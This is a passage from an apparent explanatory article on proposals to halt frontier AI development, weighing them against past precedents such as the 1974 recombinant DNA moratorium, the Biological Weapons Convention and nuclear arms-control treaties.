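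Other governments have mostly made promises. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. He can call meetings and propose a text but cannot make either of the leading AI powers accept inspections.

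### Earlier attempts to hold back a technology

Biologists once agreed to halt some of their own research. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because the resulting organisms might spread disease. Scientists around the world largely complied. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar replaced the moratorium with safety rules that forbade a few experiments and required sealed laboratories for others. Regulators later relaxed the rules as evidence grew that the work was safe.

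This is a good precedent for a short pause with a clear purpose, but a weaker one for halting AI. The biologists had hardly any commercial competitors, and no government believed that the first country to splice a gene would dominate the world. They could also test their fears safely by studying weakened bacteria in sealed rooms. AI researchers do not yet have an equally reliable way to contain a system more intelligent than they are.

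The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Frontier training would be easier to detect than germ research, which can hide in an ordinary vaccine factory. But algorithm research would be about as hard to detect as germ research, and the draft depends on stopping both frontier training and algorithm research.

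Nuclear arms control has a better record, largely because inspectors could count missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 of them under a 1987 treaty despite deep distrust. The Non-Proliferation Treaty now has 191 members, and far fewer countries have the bomb than experts feared in the 1960s. But India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside the treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. The world has survived those failures because a few more warheads did not let anyone conquer everyone else. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, a single failure of a halt could be fatal.

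Arms control has usually been slow. The Americans and Soviets took nine years, on and off, to negotiate the START treaty of 1991, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Fear can speed up negotiations, though. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed in less than two weeks to ban most nuclear tests, after years of failed talks. They managed it by leaving out underground tests, which they could not agree how to verify. An AI agreement reached in a similar hurry would probably cover the largest data centres and leave out research on algorithms.
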